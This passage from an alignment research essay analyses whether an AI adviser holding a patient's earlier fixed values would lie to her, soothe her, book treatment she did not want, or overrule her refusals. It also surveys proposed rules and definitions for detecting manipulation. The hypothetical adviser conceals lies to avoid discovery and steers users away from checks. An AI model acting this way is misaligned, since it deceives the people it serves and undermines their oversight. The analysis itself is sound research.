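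*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found a similar result. In its model, the human tells the robot something about her preferences before it decides. If she isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot too unsure of what its user wants will keep deferring to her and be too inefficient to be useful.

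An AI that is certain of the user's utility function still has one reason to wait, because the user may have information that the AI lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in a footnote. If the patient refuses because she remembers a bad reaction to the same drug, an adviser that is sure of U0 should still stop. But this protects her only while she knows something relevant that the adviser has missed, so it doesn't help the changed patient, who agrees with the adviser about all the medical facts.

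In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) accepts that her criterion formalizes alignment but not corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction. She considers corrigibility an unnatural concept and therefore hard to formalize and build, though she thinks some weak versions may be feasible.

### An objection as evidence

For a fixed-values AI, the patient's "no" matters only as evidence about her earlier values or the facts, unless U0 gives weight to her later wishes. Suppose the adviser is 95% sure of −5 and thinks a patient with those values would wrongly refuse one time in ten. After she refuses, its confidence falls to 66%. The treatment is worthwhile only above 83%, so the adviser stops. If it thinks she would wrongly refuse half the time, its confidence falls only to 90%, and it treats her.

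Her objection counts for less the better the adviser understands how she came to change her mind. Suppose the adviser knows that she has just come back from visiting her friend. It expects her to refuse after such a visit whether she used to count failure as −5 or as −15, so her refusal is no evidence of which it was. Its confidence stays at 95%, and treating her is worth +0.70. If it had not known about the visit, it might have stopped.

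Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model has the same implication. If H's decision is unrelated to U, the expected value of waiting always lies between the plan's expected value and zero, so waiting never beats the better of acting and switching off. They use this to explain why R should not treat H as an ordinary part of the environment. But if a person's values have changed since the cut-off date, she is almost an ordinary part of the environment to an AI with fixed values, because her choices follow her present values and the AI counts only her past ones.

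The nobleman's wife is in a similar position. When her husband asks for the land back, he gives her no new evidence about what the young man wanted. She feels torn only because she thinks the man in front of her also has a claim.

### Disobeying people who make mistakes

Refusing an order can serve the person who gave it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who repeatedly gives orders to a robot. She knows her own preferences but sometimes gives an order that serves them badly. The paper compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates her preferences from her orders and does whatever is best by that estimate. The autonomy advantage is how much more reward she gets on average from the estimating robot than from the obedient one.

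They prove that the optimal robot's advantage over an obedient one is never negative, and that the optimal robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. As a robot that reliably estimates the person's preferences learns more, it comes to obey her only when her order is the best one. In their simulations, which gave the robot ten possible actions at each step, people who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the robot's disobedience, but this took longer because their orders were poorer evidence of their preferences.

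The frightened patient's case fits this result. If every chance of success is equally likely, an adviser that knew her fixed values would disobey her about 27% of the time, which would raise her average, measured by those values, from 2.8 to 3.33. For the changed patient, the same disobedience would make her worse off by an average of 0.89, measured by the values she now holds.

The theorems do not support overruling a user's present wishes when her values have changed. Milli and colleagues assume that a person's preferences never change, so a bad order can only be a mistake. Their robot also keeps learning from every order. If a user's preferences did change, a long run of new orders would gradually shift the robot's estimate of them, whereas an AI that held her values fixed would not adjust.

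The theorems also assume that the robot has a correct model of what people can care about. Suppose two clinics offer the treatment, one with a 40% chance of success and the other with 30%, and the patient asks for the 30% clinic because her sister lives next door. If the adviser's model includes only success and failure, and always ranks success higher, then no values in the model could make the 30% clinic the best choice. The adviser would therefore ignore her request from the start, even if she repeated it.

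Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, and may do worse than one that always obeys. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features is more obedient and still does better than one that always obeys. They also recommend estimating the person's preferences by maximum likelihood, which picks the preferences that make her orders most probable. A robot that does this should obey almost any first order, so if it is about to refuse one, its model is probably missing something. For now, they advise erring on the side of obedience.

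Refusals also need an outside check. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) accept that a machine may sometimes have to refuse an order. They hold that human operators should in certain cases overrule the refusal, because machines are sometimes wrong. An adviser that is certain of U0 and able to act alone has no reason to let its operators overrule it.

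### Eight ways of choosing whose values count

Fixing the values at the start is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare for people whose reward functions change. They conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

| Objective | Whose values count | Influence it rewards | Where it becomes too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each moment | making her easier to please | caution is not its main fault |
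| Final reward | those she ends with | almost anything that leaves her satisfied | caution is not its main fault |
| Initial reward | those she starts with | whatever serves them, including lock-in | it withholds help that only her later self would welcome |
| Natural shifts reward | those she would have had without the AI | whatever serves them | it gives up on helping her improve on that course |
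| Constrained real-time reward | hers at each moment, if the AI leaves their course unchanged | none | it often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | her present ones, one step ahead | influence that pays at once, such as clickbait | it gives up long-term plans |
| Privileged reward | those that someone has chosen as correct | whatever serves them | it depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | all those she could come to hold | only what each of them accepts | it often permits only inaction |

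U0 could belong in either of two rows. If the AI uses the patient's earlier values unchanged, including the fears, it has the initial-reward objective. If it first corrects them for fear and other errors, it has a privileged reward, and someone has to decide what counts as an error.

The natural shifts objective serves the changed patient better. If she would have visited her friend without any AI, it counts her new −15 from then on. But it would also count the frightened patient's −15 if her fear would have lasted without help, because it has no way to favor the values she might hold once calmer. The constrained objective also rules out any help that changes how her values develop, so the adviser could not help her out of a fear that a reward model has recorded as a value.

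Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to permit influence only where it is unambiguously desirable. An AI's policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved by one of those functions without making it worse by another. Suppose the patient gets no treatment unless the adviser arranges it, and that she could hold either −5 or −15. When the treatment's chance of success is above 60%, it is better than no treatment by both values, so the adviser can arrange it. At 40%, it is better by one value and worse by the other, so the adviser does nothing.

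This protects a patient whose values have changed, but it also keeps a frightened patient from getting help, because her panic can block the treatment just as a considered value can. The wider the range of states she could be in, the more easily the treatment is blocked. If she could be brought to count failure as −100, the adviser could arrange the treatment only if its chance of success were about 91% or more.

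Philosophers have proposed similar tests for nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. As Carroll and colleagues recount, L. A. Paul and Sunstein count a nudge as legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may approve of the manipulation, so he requires her approval both before and after. Soothing the patient until she rates failure at −6 passes Paul and Sunstein's test, because she then rates her treatment at +0.4, but it fails Pettigrew's, because she rates it at −5 beforehand.

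Pettigrew's test also explains why Ulysses is an easy case, but it doesn't settle what the nobleman's wife should do, because her husband approves of the gift at 25 and rejects it at 50. It is also unclear how to apply the test to Diana, who wants her AI trainer to leave her on the couch but no longer wants that once it gets her moving. Carroll and colleagues say that leaving her alone is roughly acceptable and that it is hard to assess whether nudging her is.

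### Whether growth is already built in

A defender of fixed values can answer the worry about lock-in without giving up U0. Kosoy's AI infers U0 from the past user's whole policy, which includes how she would respond to experiences and arguments she never encountered. On this view, the patient's earlier policy already included changing her mind if a friend's treatment failed, so an AI that understood her properly would honor the change as her own.

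This is partly right. Suppose the patient's policy covers the five treatments that illustrated Kosoy's formula, with chances of success from 10% to 90%, both before and after she visits a sick friend. She would accept treatments with at least a 50% chance of success before the visit, and at least a 70% chance after it. Under a function that counts failure as −5 before the visit and −15 after it, her ten answers are the best of all 1,024 possible policies. If failure always counts as −5, five other policies do at least as well as hers, and if it always counts as −15, four others do. The conditional function beats both simpler ones if its description is less than about 2.3 bits longer than theirs, and more choices of this kind would raise that limit.

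So U0 can allow for growth in her values, and an adviser with the conditional function would respect her refusal once she had visited. But it would still gain a point by keeping her from visiting.

The same reasoning applies to changes that nobody would call growth. Her policy also includes how she would respond to a week of soothing. Suppose she would stop minding failure altogether, and the inferred function includes this too. The treatment is then worth +4 after the soothing, so the adviser soothes her. The scoring function never changes, because it already covered all these cases before the adviser existed. But the adviser again gains by making her easy to satisfy, which fixing the values was supposed to prevent.

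A person's policy describes how she would respond to a friend's story, a statistic, a week of soothing or a skilled propagandist, but not which of those responses are growth. Identifying growth requires another standard, and one candidate is what she would want under idealized conditions, such as knowing more and thinking faster. Carroll and colleagues count this as a privileged reward and doubt anyone could observe a person in such a state.

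The patient's own earlier opinion about which changes to trust is a more promising standard. The adviser could work out what she would have said if asked. She might have said that she would trust a change caused by seeing a friend's illness but not one caused by a week of soothing. That would settle her case, and it respects her more than any outside standard could. It works less well for the nobleman. At 25, he would call any loss of his socialism corruption, though at 50 he might call it growing up. An AI that asked him at 25 which changes to trust would therefore hold him to his socialism at his own request.

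Kosoy suggests that conflicts like this may resolve themselves. If a person's preferences vary over time, her successive selves may behave as a single agent through superrationality, which means cooperating because others who reason the same way will too. This is plausible for small conflicts, such as how much to save each month. But the young nobleman hires a lawyer to defeat his older self rather than looking for terms that his older self could accept.

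The difficulty grows when an AI serves many people. A protocol like Kosoy's is acceptable only if maximizing the values of people alive now leaves room for later moral development, or if the resulting lock-in is an ethical success. Suppose the public of a slave-owning country in 1750 had fixed its values in an AI. The AI would have had little reason to let abolitionists be heard. A defender of the protocol could say that people's policies already included how they would respond to abolitionist arguments, but those policies also included how they would respond to a clever defense of slavery. If the AI held people to their 1750 values, they would use those values to judge whether the lock-in had been a success.

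## Whether a ban on manipulation can sit inside the fixed values or needs a separate rule

The lie about the treatment scores +1 because the patient's fixed values have so far covered only the treatment and whether it works. A defender of fixed values can object that they should also cover deception, which the patient, like other people, disliked before any AI could influence her. If the AI infers her earlier values correctly, U0 will include a penalty for deception, and the adviser won't need a separate rule against it.

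### How large the cost has to be

Suppose her fixed values subtract c points for being deceived. The false "70%" is then worth 1 − c points to her, so it leaves her worse off once c is above 1. But the gain from lying depends on the true chance of success, and at 50% it is 2.5 points before subtracting c. If c is 2, the adviser tells the truth at 40% but still lies when the true chance is between about 47% and 60%.

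If the stakes are multiplied by 100, success is worth +1,000 by her fixed values and failure −500, while her decision rule counts failure as −1,500. She makes the same choices as before, but lying to her when the chance of success is 40% now gains 100 points, so c has to exceed 100 to prevent the lie. Any fixed penalty therefore stops protecting her once the stakes are high enough.

The defender can reply that nobody dislikes all deception equally. Most people would mind a lie about surgery more than a lie about lunch. If her dislike grows in proportion to the stakes, from 4 points at the original scale to 400 at the larger one, it would be enough to rule out every lie of this kind. That preference is coherent and probably common. But some people would rather be tricked into a life-saving operation than die well informed. For them the lie scores higher under U0, and the defender can say this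 is the right result because they would have agreed to be tricked.

The adviser only inferred that the user would have agreed, and even actual consent is imperfect evidence. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026) doubts whether manipulation has any exact definition. In the comments on that essay, one reader points out that people can consent to manipulation, which then becomes something like therapy or life coaching. Another replies that some people who consent to therapy later feel that the therapist manipulated them.

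A penalty on lies also has no effect on the adviser's other methods. If c is 2, the lie is worth −1, but soothing the patient until failure counts as −6 is still worth +1, and so is booking the treatment and relying on her not to cancel. The adviser would switch to one of those. To prevent this, U0 would need a penalty for every method, including methods the patient has never heard of.

In the same comments, one reader takes roughly the defender's position, that an AI aligned with people's values must also value not manipulating them, as they themselves judge it. The reader admits that the outcome depends on how much weight the AI gives each value. If it partly wants to avoid manipulation and partly wants a future full of pink ponies, it might manipulate people a little and produce a lot of ponies. A second reader thinks such an AI would search for whatever influence produces the most ponies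 without the user calling it manipulation at the time, and that an outside observer might well call the result severe manipulation.

The first reader suggests telling the AI to disclose the most manipulative thing it is doing, so that the user can veto it. The second replies that the AI could steer the user away from asking, or arrange for someone else to ask. The first reader ends up seeing the wish not to manipulate as an extra hurdle for an AI that acts on people's values, and leans toward an AI that follows instructions, because a user could tell it not to manipulate her. In the patient's case, her health takes the place of the ponies, and the adviser has the same reason to look for ways to influence her that her values don't penalize.

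Byrnes considers letting an AI learn from people which interactions they judge to be good or bad, and worries that the AI could gradually shift those judgments. Fixing the values helps here, because the AI keeps using the judgments the patient had at the start and can't gain by changing them. But if she used to tolerate white lies from doctors and now hates them, U0 still gives them the old, smaller penalty.

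### Whether her past behavior would reveal the cost

Suppose that before she had the adviser, the patient left two doctors after catching them in lies. This could show that she dislikes being lied to, or only that she expects worse treatment from doctors who lie. In the second case, she objects to the consequences and not to the lie itself, so c is zero. The difference matters for the adviser because its lie has good consequences by U0.

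Kosoy's method of inference would give more weight to the second reading, because a utility function with a separate penalty for deception takes longer to describe than one without it. If both functions explain her choices equally well and the extra term takes three bits, the formula gives the function without the term eight times as much weight. An adviser that averages over the two functions would then count only one ninth of the penalty, so c would have to exceed 9, instead of 1, to stop the lie at 40%.

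*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges a more general doubt, raised by Armstrong and Mindermann, that behavior alone can ever determine a person's utility function. Kosoy disagrees with them, but even if she is right in general, the adviser here needs evidence of times when the patient objected to a lie that did her good. Perhaps the patient's sister once told her that a job interview was only an informal chat, so that she wouldn't panic. She got the job, found out, and turned it down because of the lie. That would show that avoiding the lie was worth more to her than the job. Most people have few experiences like this, and the stakes are usually low, so these experiences reveal little about what the patient would want if a lie could save her life.

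Kosoy's protocol can in principle do better, because it draws on the patient's whole earlier policy. She might have been willing to pay for a doctor who never lies, even after learning that his patients have slightly worse outcomes. To use this, the AI has to know her mind well enough to predict such choices, which is much harder than reading her medical history.

### Lies that nobody discovers

If she dislikes the experience of finding out about a lie, that dislike counts against the lie only when she does find out. Suppose the lie adds 1, discovery subtracts 5, and the chance of discovery is 10%. The lie's expected value is then 1 − 0.5, or +0.5, so the adviser tells it. The adviser can raise that value to +0.95 by cutting the chance of discovery to 1%. This dislike therefore gives the adviser a motive to conceal the lie, much as the threat of losing her trust did.

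If she dislikes the deception itself, the lie is worth −4 whether or not she ever learns of it. Kosoy's framework doesn't rule this out. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls for a theory in which agents can value things they never observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria, and suggests that humans are such agents. Many people say they would rather not be deceived, even if they never found out.

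The user's behavior is again incomplete evidence, because she can react only to the lies she catches. Subtle influence is even harder to catch. As Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on manipulation, people are used to systems that recommend what they buy, watch and read, and may be wrong about how those systems work. Even the designers may not recognize a strategy that a system has learned. People's past choices therefore provide the least evidence of how they feel about the forms of manipulation they notice least.

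### A cost that always wins

The defender could avoid all these calculations by supposing that the patient would never accept being deceived, whatever she stood to gain. But an ordinary utility function can't represent that preference.

Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, anyone whose choices meet a few conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One condition, continuity, requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, she finds some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Let A be a cure with no deception, B be staying ill with no deception, and C be deception. If avoiding deception always comes first, she prefers B to any gamble that includes C, even when the chance of C is one in a billion. No gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, so her preferences violate continuity.

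Kosoy treats theorems like this as evidence for expected utility, not proof, and gives more weight to how much successful theory is built on it. But her formula for inferring values compares expected utilities, so it couldn't produce a penalty that outweighs the benefits in every case, though it could produce a very large one. If no benefit in the patient's life is worth more than 1,000 points, a penalty of 10,000 would outweigh any benefit from a deception that was certain to happen.

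A penalty that large would make the adviser say as little as possible if it applied whenever the adviser left the patient with a false belief, even by accident. If explaining a scan had a one in 1,000 chance of confusing her, the explanation would lose 10 points on average, as much as a successful treatment is worth at the original stakes. The penalty could apply only to deliberate deception, but then U0 would have to define what counts as deliberate for an AI, and the patient probably never had a view about that.

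Counting deception as a harm to be weighed against others has another odd result. If a quack is about to tell the user two lies, and the adviser can keep her away from him by telling one, the weighing favors the adviser's lie, since she then hears one lie instead of two. Many people would say that an honest adviser wouldn't lie even then. They want a limit on the adviser's own actions, and a rule outside the user's values can set that limit without being weighed against anything.

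### Scoring the AI as if part of her state had not changed

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes one such rule, which changes what the AI gets credit for. The rule covers "delicate" parts of the world, where a reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since even ranking them may be unethical. The method removes any reason for the AI to influence those beliefs, so nobody has to decide which ones it should promote.

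The designers first divide the world into a delicate part Z and everything else. They choose a default action ā, such as doing nothing, and predict how Z would develop after it. The AI then evaluates each possible action a by

U(a, Z_ā)

Everything outside Z responds to the AI's action a, but Z changes as it would have under the default. The AI is therefore scored on what a achieves by other routes, but not on what it achieves by changing Z. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained this way has no control incentive on Z, because the model used to compute its score has no path from its action to Z.

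The simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position is delicate, the agent evaluates every plan as if the person stayed put. The short path then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It adapts to changes in the delicate state but doesn't cause them in order to benefit.

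For the patient who acts on −15, suppose the default is an honest report of 40% and her beliefs are delicate. The adviser then evaluates the false "70%" as if she still believed 40%. She would decline at 40%, so the lie earns 0. But soothing her still earns +1, because it works through her present values.

If the designers make her present values delicate instead, soothing earns 0 and the lie earns +1 again. This version extends the idea of fixed values, because the AI also predicts her choices as if it had not changed her present values. Farquhar and colleagues show that their method includes, as a special case, a frozen model of a user's preferences like the one Everitt and co-authors proposed in *Agent Incentives*.

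Designers can estimate the natural course in three ways. The most principled is to pick a trustworthy policy, such as that of a careful human doctor, and simulate how the patient's state would develop under it. If that is too hard, they can use a rule for how such states usually change, or assume that her state will stay as it is now.

### What the protection costs

Another patient counts failure as −5, as U0 does, but wrongly believes the treatment has a 20% chance of working. At 20%, accepting is worth −2, so she declines. If she heard the true figure of 40%, she would accept and gain a point.

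Suppose her beliefs are delicate and the default is to say nothing. The adviser evaluates the honest report as if her belief would stay at 20%. It therefore assumes she will decline, so the report scores 0, the same as silence. The adviser is indifferent between the two, and it will stay silent if speaking takes any effort.

A different default doesn't solve the problem. If the default is the honest report, the adviser evaluates every option as if the patient had heard 40% and accepted. Telling her the truth, staying silent, and telling her that the chance is 5% all earn +1. The adviser might even reserve an operating room when she is about to decline. Honest information and lies both influence her by changing her beliefs, so a rule that ignores those changes can't reward one and discourage the other.

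Carroll and colleagues would call this hiding an incentive from the system rather than removing it. Designers remove an incentive by making the influence impossible or unprofitable, for example with a heavy penalty. Here the lie to the first patient would still raise U0 by a point in reality, but the adviser calculates with a deliberately inaccurate model in which it wouldn't.

The rule also permits side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Good recommendations make the simulated users more loyal, and the researchers allowed the system to build that loyalty but treated preferences as delicate. The users' preferences drifted less than they did without the method, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Some drift remained, and it also occurred when a system recommended articles at random,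 because simply seeing a topic makes the simulated users like it more.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove, and give the example of a user who happens to be radicalized by the content he finds most interesting. Similarly, if only the patient's values are delicate, an adviser might show her videos of recovering patients because they explain the aftercare well, and the videos might also change how much she minds failure.

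The method is also hard to apply in practice because beliefs are hard to observe. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects the method needs, so designers have to rely on simulations or extra assumptions. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In the patient's case, that decision determines whether the adviser may lie to her or soothe her.

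### Comparing her with what she would have wanted otherwise

Another rule penalizes the AI for any difference between a person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms suggested this stopgap in 2024 as part of his work on corrigible AI, and Byrnes discusses it. Harms admits that he can't formally distinguish good counsel from manipulation, so the penalty applies to both and would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

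Byrnes thinks this understates the problem, because plain facts also change what people want. Harms replies in the comments that the comparison covers only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI may tell him that a store is closed, which changes his plan to go there. When he learned of an accident on his way home, he likewise took another road without changing his values. But the AI shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering.

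Byrnes then conceded he might have overstated his objection. He still doesn't expect the rule to help with the brain-like AI he works on, because he has no idea how to give such a system a goal as abstract as leaving terminal values alone.

Harms's distinction answers the objection but still allows the adviser to lie to the patient. Suppose the adviser loses 0.2 points for each point by which it changes the value she assigns to failure. Soothing her from −15 to −6 then loses it 1.8 points, more than the one point it gains. Telling her the false "70%" carries no penalty, because it changes her belief and her plan but not what she wants for its own sake. So this rule protects her terminal values but lets the AI steer her beliefs, unless it has some other reason to be honest.

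The penalty may also prevent the adviser from protecting the user. Suppose that, if the adviser did nothing, a salesman would persuade her to value a youthful appearance above her health. Keeping him away changes her values from what they would have been, so the adviser is penalized. Harms would allow an AI to tell a moving story to counteract some other pressure, but only if the story brings the person closer to what she would have wanted had the AI done nothing. In this case, what she would have wanted already reflects the salesman's influence, so the exception would not let the adviser counteract it.

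The comparison could cover only the next minute, which would leave the adviser free to build the defenses she has asked for. But starting again from her current values every minute would also let the adviser change those values slowly, in steps that are each too small to matter.

Another baseline Byrnes mentions is what the person would eventually conclude on her own with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. An AI would be manipulating her if it pushed her away from that conclusion and counseling her if it pushed her toward it. This baseline would allow the talk about philosophy. But Byrnes doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result and wonders whether a person given infinite time would go mad.

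### An adviser that doesn't mind what she concludes

A third proposal is that the AI should supply relevant information and be indifferent to what the user ends up wanting. The information may well change her mind, but the AI shouldn't select it to change her mind in a particular direction. Byrnes thinks this matches how people ordinarily think about manipulation.

He rejects it because he most wants advanced AI to discover important truths and explain them, and he doubts that an AI can explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. He would prefer an AI like a disagreeable nerd, who notices where people are confused and works out how to correct them. Such an AI would choose its words for their effect on what people believe, and since beliefs and desires are entangled, those words would also affect what people want.

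One reply in the comments suggests that the AI could try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments it has found, without trying to influence what they conclude. If they understood everything and still dismissed the argument because of some bias, the AI wouldn't try to get around the bias.

This works well for several of the patients. The adviser has a reason to correct the patient who believes 20%, which the path-specific rule didn't give it. It can't tell the frightened patient 70% or hide the scan from her. If she understands the 40% and still declines, it stops, and she ends up a point worse off by U0. If the adviser's only goal were for the patient who halves every percentage to believe the right number, it would tell her 80%. Instead it tells her 40%, explains where the figure comes from, and leaves the rest to her, because its goal is for her to understand the evidence.

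But understanding can't be just another term in the adviser's score. Suppose the adviser loses a point for every ten percentage points by which her belief is wrong. The false "70%" loses 3 points and gains 1, so it lowers the score. If the stakes are multiplied by 100, it still loses 3 but gains 100, so it raises the score. The adviser therefore has to choose what to say only for the sake of her understanding, without weighing that against U0.

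Even then, the adviser must decide what to explain. It can't convey everything it knows in an afternoon, and if it picks topics by their effect on U0, it can steer her by choosing which truths to tell. Another reader suggests allowing only certain kinds of influence. The AI would mostly answer people's questions without considering what they will do with the answers. If it worried about their decision, it would openly explain why instead of framing the facts to change their minds. The adviser could report 40% and add that it thinks she should accept, with its reasons. This reader concedes that the restriction would make some advice worse.

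None of this helps if the AI is wrong. One commenter observes that a well-meaning believer in a conspiracy theory also wants people to understand, and that it is hard to tell whether you are that believer or someone who is right. If the adviser had misread the scan, it would work just as hard to make the patient understand the scan in the same wrong way.

The table applies each rule to the patient who acts on −15, except in the last column, which concerns the patient who wrongly believes 20%.

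| Rule | Gains by lying? | Gains by soothing her? | Gains by booking the treatment? | Gains by correcting the 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values alone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed values with a cost of 2 for lies | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Path-specific, beliefs protected | no | yes | yes | no |
| Path-specific, present values protected | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Comparison with doing nothing | yes | no, if the penalty is large enough | yes | yes |
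| Words chosen only for her understanding | no | no | yes | yes |

Every rule still allows the default booking, because a booking need not change what she believes or wants. Designers could remove the incentive for it by treating her action as delicate too. The adviser would then evaluate each option as if she did what she would have done by default, so bookings, lies and good advice would all score nothing. But the adviser would still score a point by starting the treatment itself, if the hospital let it. The hospital could require her explicit consent first, though an adviser that maximizes U0 and gets credit for her choices would then have a reason to try to get her to agree.

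## Which definitions of manipulation detect the remaining incentive

Stopping the adviser from manipulating its patient, or checking whether it does, requires a definition that separates manipulation from advice. Philosophers, computer scientists and legislators have proposed several, often for manipulators whose interests conflict with the victim's. These definitions are harder to apply to an adviser that maximizes the patient's own fixed values.

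Six versions of the treatment example show what each definition would count as manipulation. In every version except the honest report, the true chance of success is 40%, U0 gives failure a value of −5, and the patient acts on a value of −15, so she would decline treatment if she were told the true chance.

- **The lie.** The adviser says 70%.
- **The silence.** The scan puts her in the 40% group, but the adviser keeps the result back. She knows that it does this, and that half of all patients have a 90% chance, so she believes 65%.
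- **The booking.** The adviser books the treatment and sends her a letter about it, and she never gets round to cancelling.
- **The warning.** The adviser reports 40%, then describes accurately and in detail how a man who declined the treatment died. She already knew the risk. But for the rest of the afternoon declining feels to her like −6 instead of 0, and she signs.
- **The honest report.** The true chance is 70%. She had supposed it was 40%, and when the adviser tells her the truth, she accepts.
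- **The soothing.** The adviser reports 40% and spends some weeks talking her out of her dread, without telling her why, until failure counts as −6.

Under U0, her acceptance is worth +5.5 after the honest report and +1 in the other cases. Under the values she held before the adviser acted, it is worth +2.5 after the honest report and −5 in the other cases.

### A shift in what she wants

One approach compares the user's preferences after the AI has acted, θ, with the preferences she would have had without it, the baseline θ_b. The AI has manipulated her if the distance d(θ, θ_b) exceeds some tolerance. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work that estimated this baseline for users of recommender systems.

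For the patient, the distance can be the change in the number she attaches to failure. Soothing her changes that number by nine points. The lie, the silence, the booking and the honest report don't change it, so the measure flags none of them. An adviser with fixed values can get its point by changing what she believes or what happens if she does nothing, and a measure of preferences detects neither.

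Whether the warning counts as changing her preferences depends on when they are measured and what counts as a preference. A questionnaire would show a large change that afternoon and none the following week. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) defines preferences broadly enough to include unconscious and automatic processes that produce a feeling of liking or disliking. By that definition, her fear is a preference while it lasts.

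Measuring preferences through choices doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an observer knows the true chance of success and sees only whether she accepts. If she would decline at 40% but accepts after the lie, he concludes that she used to value failure below −6.7 and now values it above that, though her values haven't changed. He makes the same mistake about the honest report. The true chance is 70%, but she would have declined before the report because she thought it was 40%, so he infers that she used to value failure below −23. His measure flags all six cases because it registers any change in what she does.

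### A gain that runs through her choice

An AI has a control incentive over a variable when it can raise its utility by influencing that variable. Her choice is such a variable in all six cases, since U0 rises when she accepts, and each time the adviser could have done something else that would have led her to decline. When the adviser stayed silent, the alternative was to show her the scan. The test therefore flags the honest report as well as the lie. Ranking the cases by the size of the gain makes this worse, because the adviser gains 5.5 points from the honest report and one point in each of the other cases.

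A definition based on her beliefs instead of her choice still flags the lie, the silence and the honest report, even though the report helps her. It no longer flags three ways of getting around her judgment: the booking and the soothing, which don't need her to believe anything new, and the warning, which tells her nothing she didn't know.

Whether there is a control incentive on her beliefs also depends on the adviser's other options, because the definition requires the incentive to exist under every best policy. If the same adviser can either lie or book the treatment, and each gains one point, then booking is a best policy that makes no use of her beliefs. If, in addition, no report would lead her to cancel, there is no control incentive on her beliefs, even though the adviser may still lie.

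Carroll and colleagues add that it is often unclear which nodes and arrows a diagram should have. If we drew the patient's dread as a belief about the treatment, the soothing would work through her beliefs after all. Looking inside the system may help. They cite agents trained to play capture the flag, whose neural activations matched important features of the game, such as the status of the flag. An adviser might similarly track what the patient expects and what she dreads separately, or only how likely she is to sign.

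The test is more useful for ruling out manipulation by an adviser than for establishing it. If there is no control incentive on the user's choice, the adviser has no need to steer her, and any influence it has on her is incidental to its score.

### A false belief caused on purpose

Krook (2025) notes in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that manipulation in medicine may mean undermining a patient's consent through deception, for instance by tricking her into a procedure she would otherwise have refused. This definition fits the lie exactly. Intended deception requires the AI to cause or maintain the false belief on purpose.

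"On purpose" is the harder part of the definition to apply to a machine. Carroll and colleagues describe two formal accounts of intent. Under Ashton's, an AI intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, roughly, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to yield more utility.

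Both accounts cover the lie to this patient, but they differ for a patient who counts failure as −5 and would accept at 40% anyway. Her false belief gains the adviser nothing, so Ashton's last condition fails and, by his account, the adviser didn't intend the belief. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, the adviser did intend to say "70%", because saying it scores as well as anything else it could say. A definition built on their account therefore covers lies the adviser tells because it is indifferent to the truth, while one built on Ashton's covers only lies that raise its score.

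Ashton's account also has a loophole. If an adviser sees only the consent form, it can observe her signature but not her belief. Strictly speaking, it then intends her to sign but causes her false belief without intending to.

Both accounts require access to the AI's utility function and its model of the world, which in a language model are implicit and hard to read. An experiment can avoid this requirement. Carroll and colleagues mention a definition of agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They suggest that a system that adapts its behavior to keep its influence over someone is probably planning to influence her. To test the adviser, the experimenter could keep the scan the same but present a patient who counts failure as −40 and therefore accepts only at 80% or above. An honest adviser would still say 40%, as it would to the first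 patient. If the adviser's figure instead rises from 70% to 80%, it is choosing the figure for its effect on the patient.

A perfect test for intended deception would catch the lie but miss the adviser's four other ways of getting what it wants: silence, the booking, the warning and the soothing. When the adviser stays silent, the patient's estimate of 65% is right given what she knows. After the booking, the warning or the soothing, everything she believes about the treatment is true.

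Franklin and colleagues propose a legal definition of deception that fits the lie awkwardly. It covers intentional acts that create a false or misleading impression of the system's own goals, capabilities, operations or effects, with the aim of distorting a user's understanding, preferences or behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. The false 70% is about a treatment rather than the adviser, so it comes under the definition only through one of their listed examples, misrepresenting what the system knows when a user asks for information. Also, if harm is measured by U0, the expected effect of the lie is a benefit.

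### Influence that she can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Because this definition mentions neither the manipulator's gain nor the victim's loss, an adviser's influence can count as manipulation even if the patient does better by her own fixed values.

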